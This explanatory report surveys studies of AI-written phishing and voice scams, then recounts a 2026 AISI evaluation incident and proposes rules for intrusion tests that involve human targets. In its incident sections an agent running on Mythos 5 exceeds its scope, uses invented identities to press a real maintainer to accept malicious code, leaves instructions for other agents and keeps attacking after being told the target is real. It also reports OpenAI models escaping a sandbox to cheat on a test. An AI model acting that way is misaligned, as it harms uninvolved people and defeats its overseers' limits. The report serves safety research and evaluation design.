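Four studies with published rates give a reasonable picture of the evidence on real people. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) tested people recruited around universities. *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) tested older volunteers in California. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) was a field experiment on staff at the Technical University of Braunschweig in Germany. *AI voice phishing performs on par with human scammers* is the researchers' summary of their 2026 survey experiment on scam calls.

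| Study | Participants | What they knew beforehand | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heiding and colleagues | 101 people from university circles | They would receive targeted marketing emails | Emails by human experts; ordinary spam | Clicked: AI 54%, AI with human help 56%, experts 54%, spam 12% |
| Czybik and colleagues | 7,741 university employees | A phishing exercise would take place in the coming weeks | Personalised emails by a human expert; generic emails | Clicked: personalised AI 10.0%, personalised human 24.2%, generic 3.7% (AI) and 4.1% (human) |
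| Heiding and Lermen | 108 older volunteers | They were in a behavioural study on emails | No human-written emails | 11% clicked at least once |
| *AI voice phishing performs on par with human scammers* | 4,100 US adults | They were rating a recording or transcript | Human voices | 16.5% said they would or might comply |

The click rates in different rows are hard to compare. Heiding and colleagues' participants were expecting emails from strangers and had no reason to suspect phishing. The employees in Braunschweig had received training materials and been told to delete anything suspicious, which probably made them more careful. But the researchers had the university's spam filter let their emails through, which a real attacker could not count on.

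The studies also obtained permission in different ways. Heiding and colleagues recruited volunteers individually, concealed the real purpose and explained it afterwards. An institutional review board, which checks research on human subjects, examined the plan first. In Braunschweig, the experiment was part of the university's regular phishing training, which the administration and the staff committee had approved. The university also required a briefing beforehand and a debriefing afterwards. As in a bank's red-team test, the institution gave its approval, but a body representing the employees also had a say, which TIBER-EU does not require.

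### Is AI as good as a human phisher?

Heiding and colleagues found that AI-written emails did as well as those of human experts, but Czybik and colleagues found that a human expert did more than twice as well as the AI.

Chance may be part of the explanation. Heiding and colleagues divided 101 people into four groups, so each rate comes from about 25 people. The 54% click rate they measured for AI is consistent with a true rate from about 35% to 70%. Only 60 of the 101 participants either clicked or claimed their reward within a week, which suggests that some never opened the emails. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026), the journal version of the study, gives the same rates for the same participants, so it is not a replication.

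The human experts' task also differed between the two studies. In the earlier one, the experts sent one semi-personalised email to everyone in their group, while the AI wrote a separate email to each recipient using information it had found about them online. That information was accurate and useful in 88% of cases. The AI had more personal detail to use, but only matched the experts. The comparison in Braunschweig was fairer. A senior researcher with experience of phishing wrote to 100 people individually, using the same information as the AI, with five minutes for research and two for writing.

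The two studies also used different models. Heiding and colleagues mainly used GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, among the best available in 2024. Czybik and colleagues chose smaller open models that an attacker could run privately, avoided elaborate prompting, and describe their result as a conservative lower bound. Neither study tested models close to today's strongest, so the human expert's lead in Braunschweig may no longer exist.

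AI has a clearer advantage in cost. Czybik and colleagues put the cost of a personalised email at about $0.03, or about $0.30 per click at a 10% click rate, whereas their human expert needed about 29 minutes per click. An attacker who can settle for any employee at a large organisation should therefore prefer the AI, but one who has to convince a particular employee may care more about the success rate than the price, and on these figures would still choose the human.

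### How much personalisation helps

Czybik and colleagues report that personalised AI emails almost tripled the click rate of generic ones. BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where some of the researchers work, puts the increase at 2.4 times. Both figures are roughly right, because the first uses the AI-written generic email as its baseline and the second uses the human-written one.

Both probably overstate the benefit, because the researchers could only personalise emails for employees with some public information online, while most of the generic emails went to employees without any. As a check, the researchers also sent generic emails to a few hundred employees with public information. In this group, the AI-written generic email had click rates of 5.6% to 7.6%, depending on how much information was available, compared with 6.3% to 12.7% for the personalised emails in the same categories. Personalisation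 therefore raised the click rate by about half among similar people, but this estimate is rough because each generic email went to only about 100 people per category.

More information about a target did not make the AI's emails more convincing. Employees with the longest profiles clicked on 6.3% of the personalised emails, about half the rate of the other two categories. Czybik and colleagues found that the models paraphrased long profiles more loosely, which made the emails less specific. These employees may also have been harder to deceive in general, although the difference in their response to generic emails was not statistically significant.

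Other researchers have tested AI-written emails that were not personalised. Czybik and colleagues cite a study by Weinz and colleagues with 36,699 participants, in which click rates exceeded 30% in some organisations, particularly smaller ones. They also cite Bethany and colleagues, who tested what MITRE calls internal spearphishing at a university and found that AI could match human authors. These results suggest that the organisation and the type of email matter at least as much as whether AI wrote the message.

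Two more recent studies measure opinions of emails rather than clicks. In *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), working participants described their jobs, and a model generated emails with varying amounts of personal detail. Participants rated how convincing each email was and said whether they would open the link, investigate, delete the email or report it. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), one group rated AI-generated emails and another rated real phishing emails, with harmless ones mixed in. These designs are easier to run ethically because nobody has to be tricked. But participants asked to judge an email pay it unusual attention, so their ratings are a weak guide to what they would do when busy.

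### Older people

In Heiding and Lermen's study of older people, 12 of the 108 volunteers clicked on at least one email. The researchers call these people "compromised", but they measured only clicks. Reuters, whose journalists helped with the study, reports in *We set out to craft a phishing scam* that the volunteers were unpaid and that nobody took money or banking information from them.

The 11% is also a rate per person. Most participants received more than one email, and the rate per email was 12 out of 268, or about 4.5%. The per-person rate is more relevant to an organisation worried about whether an attacker will find any way in, while the per-email rate is more useful for comparing messages.

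The study cannot establish that older people are especially vulnerable to AI, because it had no younger group and no human-written emails. Differences between models are also hard to interpret. The 91 messages from Meta's model drew 8 clicks and the 33 from GPT drew none, but there were only nine different emails, so the result may depend more on an email's topic than on the model that wrote it. Heiding and Lermen note that the true risk could be higher, since people who know they are in a study on emails and receive several within days may be on their guard.

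### Calls and long conversations

Researchers have published less about how AI performs on the telephone than about its emails.

Each of the 4,100 adults surveyed heard one recording or read one transcript, rather than receiving a call, and then said whether they would comply with the request. The 16.5% counted as complying include those who were unsure. Rates varied widely between the five scam scenarios, and the highest was 36.1%, for one that used a cloned voice. Two scenarios with human voices reached 24.1% and 32.6%, so high rates were not specific to AI.

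Participants were poor at telling AI voices from human ones. They identified AI voices correctly about 70% of the time but recognised human voices as human less than half the time, so they seem to have been suspicious of every caller. The best predictor of compliance was how persuasive the caller seemed, whether or not the listener thought it was an AI. An AI caller may therefore not have to pass as human to succeed, at least with people judging a recording.

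Figueiredo (2024), in *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*, had an AI system called ViKing hold live telephone conversations. ViKing combined a language model with software that converts speech to text and back. In a controlled experiment with 240 participants, it persuaded many to reveal sensitive information, including some who had been explicitly warned about such calls. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), a study of how people perceive synthetic voices, describes ViKing's success rates as substantial. Disclosure is stronger evidence than a click or a survey answer because the participant gave the caller something an attacker might use.

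Another small study, *It Really Worked!*, examined calls that used a familiar-looking number and the cloned voice of someone the participant knew. It had 14 participants, in seven pairs of relatives or friends, which is enough to learn how people experience such a call but far too few to estimate how often one would succeed.

Some attacks require trust that builds over days or weeks. WIRED's *AI Scammers Are Better at Building Trust Than Humans* (2026) describes an experiment by researchers at four universities on text-based romance scams that end in fake investments. The results suggest that AI could run most of such a scam without a human, and do it more effectively than a human would. This matters for intrusions that depend on gaining a particular employee's trust. However, an employee at work has colleagues to ask and procedures to follow, and may be much harder to isolate than someone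 chatting privately at home.

### From a click to a compromise

Heiding and colleagues include the difference between a click and a successful attack in their own economic model. They calculate the expected revenue from targeting one person as

*r* = *m* × *p* × *q*

where *m* is the money a successful attack would bring in, *p* is the probability that the person clicks, and *q* is the probability that a click leads to any revenue. Their experiment measured *p*. It could not measure *q*, because the link led only to a survey.

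The same reasoning applies to breaking into an organisation, because an employee who clicks may still have to enter a password or approve a login, and the organisation's software may block the attempt. With a 54% click rate, an attacker would have about a 5% chance of getting in through each person if one click in ten gave access, and a 27% chance if one in two did. The published studies do not show which figure is closer to the truth, and the true figure surely differs between organisations.

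A low click rate isn't necessarily reassuring either. In Braunschweig, 330 people clicked on a personalised AI email, and an intruder may need only one of them. Click rates also don't measure how many people report an email, and a single report could alert the defenders before the attacker gets any further.

None of these tests required an AI system to obtain physical access through a person.

### Do simulated victims respond as people do?

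Simulated victims would avoid most of the ethical problems of testing on people, and evaluators could reset them after every run. Their usefulness depends on whether they react as real employees would. Irregular bases its simulated employees on security research, and Meta checked its judge against human raters, but neither has published a comparison of how simulated victims and real people respond to the same messages.

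Heiding and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. They asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to rate how suspicious various emails were, including the 51 AI-written ones they had sent to participants. It flagged 97.25% of 363 phishing emails and none of 18 legitimate ones. The phishing emails it missed, about ten, were all ordinary ones taken from online databases. It caught all nine expert-written examples and every AI-written email, although more than half of the people who received the AI-written emails had clicked. Most people, by contrast, avoided the ordinary spam, but most of those who received the experts' email fell for it.

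The comparison is imperfect because the researchers asked the model to look for suspicious emails, whereas the participants were just reading their inboxes. A model told to play a hurried employee would probably be easier to deceive. But the result would then depend on how gullible the designer told the model to be, so a 50% success rate might reflect those instructions more than the attacker's ability.

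Simulated victims could also be too easy to deceive, because a model playing a victim normally answers every message, while real people often ignore messages. It is also unclear which personal details should make a simulated employee more vulnerable. For the models tested in Braunschweig, knowing more about a target did not always make deception easier, though a designer might reasonably assume it would.

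These problems affect absolute success rates most. If one AI system does much better than another against the same simulated employees, that is some evidence that it is better at deception, although the ranking could change with real people. A more direct check would be to give simulated employees the emails from a completed human study and see whether they reproduce its pattern of clicks. The Braunschweig experiment would suit this well because its click rates ranged from 3.7% to 24.2% across four types of email. The simulation could be corrected if it ranked the four types in the right order but doubled every click rate, but it would be of little use if the generic emails got the most clicks.

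## What happened when AI agents under test approached real people without permission?

In July 2026, an AI agent that AISI was testing tried to deceive real people as one step in a longer attack. AISI had not planned this. The agent, which ran on Anthropic's Mythos 5, was supposed to find protected data inside a cyber range, but it could also reach the open internet, where it picked out a software project unrelated to the test.

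### The AISI incident of 25 to 28 July 2026

AISI used seven models in 122 runs to compare an existing range with a new one. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, the agents had internet access and AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which normally block dangerous activity. In 10 runs, an agent went beyond the test's limits and acted on the live internet. AISI counted 19 such actions.

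Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs, and the remaining five models took none in 44 runs. AISI traces most of the actions to one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent.

The runs were not fully independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. Therefore, 9 runs in 43, about a fifth, is a poor estimate of how often Mythos 5 would do this on its own.

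XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that in the most serious run, Mythos 5 started with permitted methods. When those failed, it concluded that its target obtained software from GitHub, a site where programmers publish and jointly edit code. It chose a project there without properly checking whether the project was linked to the range, and proposed a change that contained malicious code. Such a change needs approval from a maintainer, who decides what goes into the project. The agent researched the maintainers, wrote to them and used invented identities to press for approval. It also left instructions for other AI systems to follow.

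The maintainer refused, and an outside developer warned publicly that the code was malicious, but the agent kept trying until it used up its allowance of text and the run ended. One member of the public suspected the code, so they ran it in an isolated environment. The agent briefly had access to that environment, according to a diagram from AISI's technical report that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduces.

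AISI discovered the activity on 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. It stopped all the runs within an hour. It later worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left there and notify the users the agents had contacted. AISI has found no resulting harm.

### AISI's explanation

AISI's basic explanation is that the agents were trying to complete their task. Mythos 5 had a difficult goal and kept looking for other ways to reach it, and some that it found involved deceiving people.

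Mistakes in the task made this worse. In some runs, the instructions put the network needed for the intended solution off limits, so the agent had no permitted way to succeed. XenoSpectrum reports that Mythos 5 tried to attack the forbidden network in 7 of 10 such runs. This count is separate from the 10 runs with actions on the live internet. AISI adds that the mistakes do not fully explain what happened, because agents also went out of bounds in some runs with correct instructions.

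AISI had not told the agents to avoid social engineering or specified what they were forbidden to do on the internet. A bank's testers would have had rules of engagement covering this. AISI says it was not clear that models trained to behave well needed such instructions. A written ban would probably have helped, but the 7 runs in which Mythos 5 ignored an explicit limit suggest it would not always have been enough.

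Finally, AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran. The unauthorised activity began on 25 July, and nobody noticed it for three days.

### Did the agent treat the maintainer as a real person?

In August, AISI could not say when the agent understood that its actions were real, or how far it believed the situation was a fictional test. During the run, Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas". If it had good reason to think they were part of the exercise, the incident would look more like a misunderstanding than disregard for people.

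Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in AISI's follow-up study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, by replaying the incident in a simulation with no internet access. When an agent on a long task runs out of room for its history, it replaces the history with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and removed wording that misleadingly described real people as simulated. They then added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real, uninvolved person and that the internet was real. They let the model carry on in some runs and asked it about the maintainer in others.

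With about four additions, Mythos 5 began to answer, more often than not, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but its behaviour did not change. Even with all 16 additions, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. "Continued" includes preparing a harmful action as well as attempting one.

The researchers also added a section to the summary with an instruction not to attack. Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 runs, which they find concerning, but that was down from 25 of 25. The direct instruction worked much better than facts from which the model could have inferred that it shouldn't attack.

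Mythos 5 often gave poor reasons for saying that the maintainer was simulated. One was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but such files are common in projects run by people. It also argued that a properly designed exercise would never require an attack on a stranger, so the stranger had to be part of the exercise. That assumes the attack was part of the exercise. All the clearly invalid reasons the researchers found supported the conclusion that let the model continue.

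Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training may have favoured conclusions that help a model finish its task. They had no detailed information about the training, so this explanation remains a hypothesis. Their evidence also comes largely from the model's own answers and written reasoning, which may not reflect what drove its behaviour. Still, missing information does not easily explain the attack, because Mythos 5 continued it after receiving that information.

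Six of the seven models in this comparison, including Mythos 5, frequently continued the attack in situations where, if asked, they said it would harm a real person. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between answers and actions was clear in just three of the models: Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5.

### Would other models do the same?

To find out how common the behaviour is, Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated hacking challenges. Each gave the model a permitted target, a summary of failed attempts to reach it, and an opportunity to attack somebody unconnected with the task. All the people in the challenges were simulated.

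| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason given for not doing so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
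| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical barriers |

A low rate does not always mean restraint. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code, mostly because it met or expected practical difficulties, so a more capable model with the same tendencies might have gone further. Opus 4.8 created a false identity in 27% of its runs and influenced a simulated reviewer in 6%, but these rates could be too low because it often ran out of room before the end.

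The results for newer models are harder to interpret. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of its runs that the results it was getting were fabricated, so it might behave differently on a real network. The later Anthropic models often raised the possibility that someone was testing their conduct, which may be why they behaved well. Mythos 5 raised it in only 2% of runs.

AISI and Anthropic disagree about why the newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic suggests better training may have contributed, while AISI cannot rule out that the models recognised the test. The improvement was smaller in Anthropic's own simulations. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that severely harmful actions fell from roughly 80% of runs with Mythos 5 to about 30% with Mythos 5.1. In AISI's scenarios, the rate for delivering malicious code fell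 from 60% to almost nothing. The two tests measured different things, but their results differ enough that neither is a safe guide to how Mythos 5.1 would behave elsewhere.

### What the incident reveals about the ability to deceive

The incident is much better evidence of what Mythos 5 may try than of how well it can deceive people. AISI had not designed a test of deception, so it had not chosen whom the model would approach, defined success or fixed the number of attempts. No human attacker approached the same maintainer in the same way, so the incident does not show whether a skilled person would have done better.

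The attempts also failed, although AISI says several nearly succeeded and were stopped by human vigilance rather than a technical barrier. That is a fair warning to other projects, but it does not show how often such attempts succeed.

The failure also does not support an inability argument, because nobody had tried to get the best possible deception out of the model. The agent had also chosen the wrong project, so it would probably not have reached its flag even if the maintainer had approved the code. It might do better against a helpdesk that could reset a password.

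The incident does show that a model with a purely technical goal can turn to deception without being told to. AISI had never seen a model aim social engineering at real people. Unlike the agents in Lin and colleagues' university test, the AISI agent was stuck while pursuing a fixed objective, which gave it a reason to involve a person. A developer therefore cannot assume that a model will leave people alone just because its evaluators left them out of the test.

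### The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed incidents of their own in the same month. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that its models had escaped an isolated test environment, reached the internet without permission and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The models did this to cheat on a cybersecurity test, according to *Washington Can’t Afford to Ignore AI’s Warning Shot* (2026), a commentary from the US think tank CNAS. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes agents coordinating the attack over several days on an unauthorised message board.

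On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reported a fourth, from January 2026. All four occurred in evaluations built by the same outside partner. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records of model activity and found no other cases as serious.

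These disclosures concern intrusions into systems, whereas the AISI agent wrote to individuals and tried to win them over. But an attack on a system can also reach the people who use it. In one of the Anthropic incidents, Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository where programmers download code.

OpenAI's models broke out to reach the internet, while Anthropic's were connected to it by mistake and AISI's were connected on purpose.

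### Could AISI have foreseen it?

Willison was surprised that AISI had not restricted the agents' internet access. Since AISI had also disabled the filters, he considers the attacks on real targets "entirely unsurprising". The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank, takes a similar view in *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026).

AISI replies that it wants to measure what a model can really do, and that a capable human attacker would have internet access. The agents also needed to download tools. AISI had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and admits that it did not revisit this judgement quickly enough as models improved.

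This is a good reason to allow some internet access, but not unlimited access. An agent can download tools without being able to open accounts or write to strangers, and AISI already used finer network controls in all its other evaluations. It also had a warning from OpenAI's announcement, four days before the first unauthorised actions in its own test. AISI has a stronger defence for not foreseeing the exact form the behaviour took, because a reasonable evaluator could have expected an agent to probe the wrong computer without expecting it to invent several people and argue with a maintainer.

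### Changes to AISI's tests, and the independent review

AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations after the incident and promised three changes before resuming them: tighter control of internet access, monitoring of evaluations as they run, and a review of how it designs them. By 1 October it had made all three changes, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre, and could resume most of its testing, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Its staff must now justify internet access for each evaluation instead of granting it by default. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that open internet access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests.

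The new monitoring is meant to flag or block forbidden actions as they happen. AISI also said it would check that each task can be solved by the intended route, which should prevent a repeat of the faulty instructions. It scanned around 40,000 records of past evaluations for cases it had missed, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

eWeek reports that Anthropic also paused some of its external cyber evaluations and kept a later Claude model out of the UK's pre-release testing. If other developers did the same, AISI would have less chance to find this kind of behaviour before release.

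AISI announced in August that it wanted METR to review the incident independently, and the two were still agreeing on the scope. When AISI first published its follow-up study on 23 October, it was sharing the transcripts with METR, and the review was still to come. Until METR reports, the detailed accounts of the incident come from AISI, which ran the test, and the company that built the model. They worked closely together and discussed their findings but published separate analyses.

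METR's other reviews do not fill this gap. Its August investigation covered the OpenAI incident. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's general claims about risk, using only the company's internal report.

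## What would a complete AI intrusion evaluation with human targets have to specify?

After the July incident, AISI changed its tests to keep agents away from people not involved in the tests. An evaluation that deliberately includes people must also specify who may be a target, what the agent may do to them and who can stop it.

No organisation appears to have published a complete set of such rules or proposed TLPT as the model for them, though a developer or government may have a private set. The requirements below come from the published rules for bank tests, lessons from recent AI evaluations and texts on research ethics. They are not a standard, and nobody seems to have tried all of them in one test.

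### Proposals that come close

Rodriguez and colleagues use AI evaluations to inform red-team tests, rather than the reverse. They want human red teams to plan attacks using both their knowledge of attackers' techniques and evidence of how much AI reduces the cost of each stage. A bank's testers could then imitate a criminal group that uses AI. People would still carry out the attack, and the test would still assess the bank rather than the AI.

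Security companies also use the vocabulary of TLPT for tests in which the AI system is the target. For example, one of the services in LevelBlue's *Two Approaches for Offensive Testing of AI Systems* is a "threat-led" assessment of this kind.

*Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, discusses when to run an assessment. The considerations include planned increases in a model's size, early signs of new abilities and whether the developer could reverse a release. Timing matters when the targets are human because nobody should deceive people more often than necessary. The European Commission similarly wants to restrict TLPTs to firms important enough to justify the complexity and risk. A developer could likewise reserve human targets for models that have already done well against simulated ones.

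### Independent oversight and attestation

A TIBER-EU test manager can refuse to recognise a test, and the European Commission wants the authority overseeing a test to validate decisions that could affect its effectiveness or risks. For CBEST, the Bank of England supplies contract clauses that require the firm to hand over its providers' draft and final documents if the regulator asks.

The host of an AI intrusion evaluation, whose staff and systems the agent attacks, wants to look secure. The agent's developer may want its model to look harmless, and could achieve that by making little effort to draw out the model's best performance. A human red team hired by a bank has less reason to hold back, because it may not be hired again if it finds nothing.

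The overseer has to check the attacker as carefully as the target. Under TIBER-EU, testers disclose their team's members and each person's experience, and the ECB requires a revised test plan if the team changes. The nearest equivalent for an AI system is a record of the model version, its instructions, its tools and any safety filters the evaluators switched off. Changing one of these during the test would be like replacing a member of the red team.

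The evaluation would also have to specify checks on whoever builds the test environment. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the problem that a customer disclosed on 30 July 2026, the date of Anthropic's announcement, to a single evaluation scenario, and says that all later public disclosures concerned the same underlying issue. An overseer who inspected only the developer would have missed the fault.

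An attestation could follow the TIBER-EU pattern and record the conditions of the test instead of a grade. It would list the model version, the dates, the number of runs, the kind of human target, any help the agent received and any breach of the rules. It is unclear who would sign it. AISI could hardly attest to its own evaluations, and it sought an outside review by METR only after the July incident.

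How much to publish is also unsettled. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) argues that an evaluation's design, scoring and difficulty should be clear and ideally open to inspection. Irregular keeps its scenarios private so that models cannot memorise them. Evaluators have another reason for secrecy when the targets are human, because the agent's messages could help criminals or embarrass the people who answered. One compromise would be to show the overseer everything and publish only the scoring rules, the number of people approached and the results.

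### A control team that can stop an agent in time

Both bank frameworks let the control team halt a test, but they were written for human attackers. TIBER-EU testers report at least weekly, and the ECB notes they may need to contact the control team urgently, for example before trying to capture a flag. An AI agent can write to many people between reports and may not check with the control team first. AISI took three days to notice the problem in its July runs, then stopped them within an hour.

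The software around the agent would therefore have to pause it at agreed points. These could include its first message to a person, its first use of access that a person has given it, and the final action on a flag. If a pause delays a reply by an hour, the employee may lose interest or grow suspicious, so a very cautious control team could make the agent look less capable than it is.

The control team would need members from both the host and the evaluator. The host knows which systems and staff are at risk, but only the evaluator can shut off the model.

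Shutting off the model does not remove what it leaves behind. In July, later agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had created. The ECB lists "scope and date kill switches" among its clean-up measures, which presumably stop the testers' tools from working outside the agreed systems or after an agreed date. An agent's accounts need similar limits. Evaluators would still have to decide which events trigger a halt and how quickly it must take effect, since the bank frameworks leave both to judgement.

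### Scenarios based on intelligence

TIBER-EU and CBEST scenarios come from an outside intelligence provider. The CBEST test plan then breaks each scenario into steps. For each step, the Bank of England wants testers to state the prerequisites, the target action, the expected result and the conditions for requesting help. AI evaluators could adopt this format almost unchanged. Irregular already builds its scenarios from real incidents.

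The attacker in an AI scenario could be a criminal using the model or the model acting on its own. Anthropic's data on banned accounts gives some idea of what criminals want from AI. There is much less evidence about what an unsupervised agent would do, and the July incident is one of the few detailed cases. TIBER-EU allows only one scenario per test to depart from the threat intelligence. That limit may be too strict for an attacker with such a short history, but nobody has proposed a better one.

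### Scope, flags and routes

TIBER-EU testers may break in through any part of a firm's computer infrastructure. This works because professionals can usually tell which systems belong to the firm. The AISI agent either could not tell or did not try to, and it attacked a software project that it had not properly linked to its target. An AI evaluation therefore needs to list the systems and people the agent may approach and rule out everything else. The evaluators also have to check that the agent can reach the flag within those limits, as AISI now intends to do.

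A single flag at the end would not show how the model's interactions with people went. Evaluators could add one flag for getting a reply, another for obtaining access and a third for using that access in the next technical step. The Irregular team already records several ways models fail on CyScenarioBench, such as taking the wrong branch, planning themselves into a dead end or losing track of earlier information. It would be useful for the published results to include refusals by employees as well.

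The evaluation also has to specify whether the agent chooses its own route. An agent that can choose might exploit a server and never contact anyone, in which case the test provides no evidence about deception. If the evaluators tell it to go through people, they can measure how well it deceives but not whether it would have chosen to. A complete evaluation probably needs both kinds of run.

### Three kinds of human target

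Evaluators can test an agent on employees who do not know about the test, on consenting participants, or on simulated employees.

| | Unaware employees | Recruited participants | Simulated employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realism | Highest, because they are doing their real jobs | Lower, because they know they are in a study | Uncertain without a comparison with real people |
| Consent | The employer's, perhaps with a staff body's approval | Each person's own, though researchers may conceal details | Not needed |
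| Privacy | The agent may handle personal data that nobody offered | Participants can limit what the agent sees | No risk if the data is invented |
| Repeatability | Poor, because people remember and talk to colleagues | Moderate, because each new round needs new people | High, because evaluators can reset them |

### What research ethics allows

A bank test is a kind of audit, but an evaluation that deceives people to learn about a model is closer to research on human subjects, which has its own rules.

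The *Menlo Report*, a guide to ethics in computer research that the US Department of Homeland Security published in 2012, has four principles. Respect for persons normally means informed consent, and it extends to people the research affects who are not its subjects, such as the maintainer in the July incident. Beneficence means weighing likely benefits against likely harms and reducing the harms. Justice means choosing subjects fairly, for example by not burdening junior helpdesk staff just because they are easy to reach. Respect for law and the public interest means checking what is legal, being open about methods and taking responsibility for what happens.

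Deception conflicts with informed consent, but research rules permit it in limited cases. Under the Common Rule, which governs US federally supported research on people, an ethics board may waive consent under three main conditions. The study must pose no more than minimal risk, it must be impracticable to do with consent, and the waiver must not harm the subjects' rights or welfare. Where appropriate, the researchers must inform people afterwards. The American Psychological Association's ethics code also permits deception only if no effective method without it is feasible. It forbids psychologists to deceive people about research likely to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress.

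Minimal risk roughly means no more harm or discomfort than people encounter in daily life. A single phishing email probably qualifies, since most office workers already receive them. A conversation over several days in which an agent wins an employee's trust and then exploits it less clearly qualifies.

A private company that tests its own model may fall outside these rules. In that case, they would apply only if the company adopted them voluntarily, and the overseer could make adoption a condition of the attestation.

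### Unaware employees

The best evidence of what would happen in an attack comes from employees who are busy with real work and have colleagues to consult and procedures to follow. Threat-led penetration tests (TLPTs) target such employees, with the employer's consent.

That consent is a weaker basis for an AI evaluation. When a bank deceives its own staff to test its defences, its staff and customers benefit from the repairs. If an evaluator used the bank's staff to measure a model, the developer and the public would benefit most, and the bank would be volunteering its employees for somebody else's research. The bank would also learn something about its weaknesses, but it could learn much of that from an ordinary TLPT.

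The phishing experiment in Braunschweig, which had the staff committee's approval and gave advance warning, offers a partial solution. A warning that covered a whole year instead of a few weeks should affect behaviour less, because few people would stay on guard that long. The employer could also let people opt out during that time, although those who stayed in might be unusually confident or trusting.

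An employer cannot consent on behalf of people outside the organization. While researching an employee, an agent may come across relatives, friends or former colleagues. Most human testers would see that contacting them was unacceptable, but an agent needs an explicit list of the people it may contact.

Employees may also need protection from their employer. The Bank of England keeps staff names out of the regulator's copy of a CBEST report, but not necessarily out of the firm's. In an AI evaluation, the aim is to measure the model, so the evaluator doesn't need to tell managers who believed the agent and could give the host totals for each department instead. Those totals might still identify someone in a department of three people.

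### Recruited participants

Participants in a study can consent to deception themselves. Heiding and colleagues concealed the purpose of their experiment until it was over. Evaluators could instead tell people that someone will try to deceive them, without revealing when or how, and let them decline.

So far, most recruited participants have only received emails or judged recordings, which leaves out everything an intruder does after the first contact. A fuller evaluation could hire people for several weeks to staff a mock company with a working network, a helpdesk and rules for approving requests. If the agent deceived one of them, it could use the access it gained without putting real customers at risk.

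This would be expensive, and the participants would know that the company was fake. They might be less careful than a bank's employees because they had little to lose, or more careful because they expected a trick. A bonus for good work could make the job feel more serious, but a bonus for spotting attacks would probably make people too suspicious.

### Simulated employees

Simulated employees avoid these problems, but their designer decides how gullible they are. The evaluator should therefore publish how cautious they are, how often they refuse ordinary requests and how their responses compare with those of real people.

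Simulated targets are safe only if the agent cannot reach anyone else. In the incidents at Anthropic, models mistakenly had access to the real internet. Evaluators therefore have to close every route to real people before they tell an agent that everyone it meets is simulated.

A sensible programme would probably use simulated employees for most runs, recruited participants to check the simulation, and unaware employees only if an important question remained. There is no published rule for how closely a simulation must match people before it can replace them.

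### Personal data

Besides the privacy safeguards in the test plan, the ECB wants testers to delete the firm's sensitive material from their own computers after finishing their final reports.

Deletion is more complicated with an AI system because an employee's replies may end up in the agent's notes, in the evaluator's transcripts and on the developer's servers. The developer could later use the replies to train a model, and the contract should forbid this. Evaluators can't delete every transcript immediately, because the overseer needs them to establish what the agent did and investigators may need them months later, as the July incident showed. Evaluators could keep one sealed copy for a fixed period. The length of that period is an open question, and the people in the transcripts may have views on it.

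### Permitted and forbidden acts

TIBER-EU's contractual bans on threats, blackmail and bribery would also suit an AI evaluation. However, a human tester who breaks them risks a lawsuit or prosecution and an agent does not, so the contracts would have to divide responsibility for breaches between the evaluator, the developer and the host.

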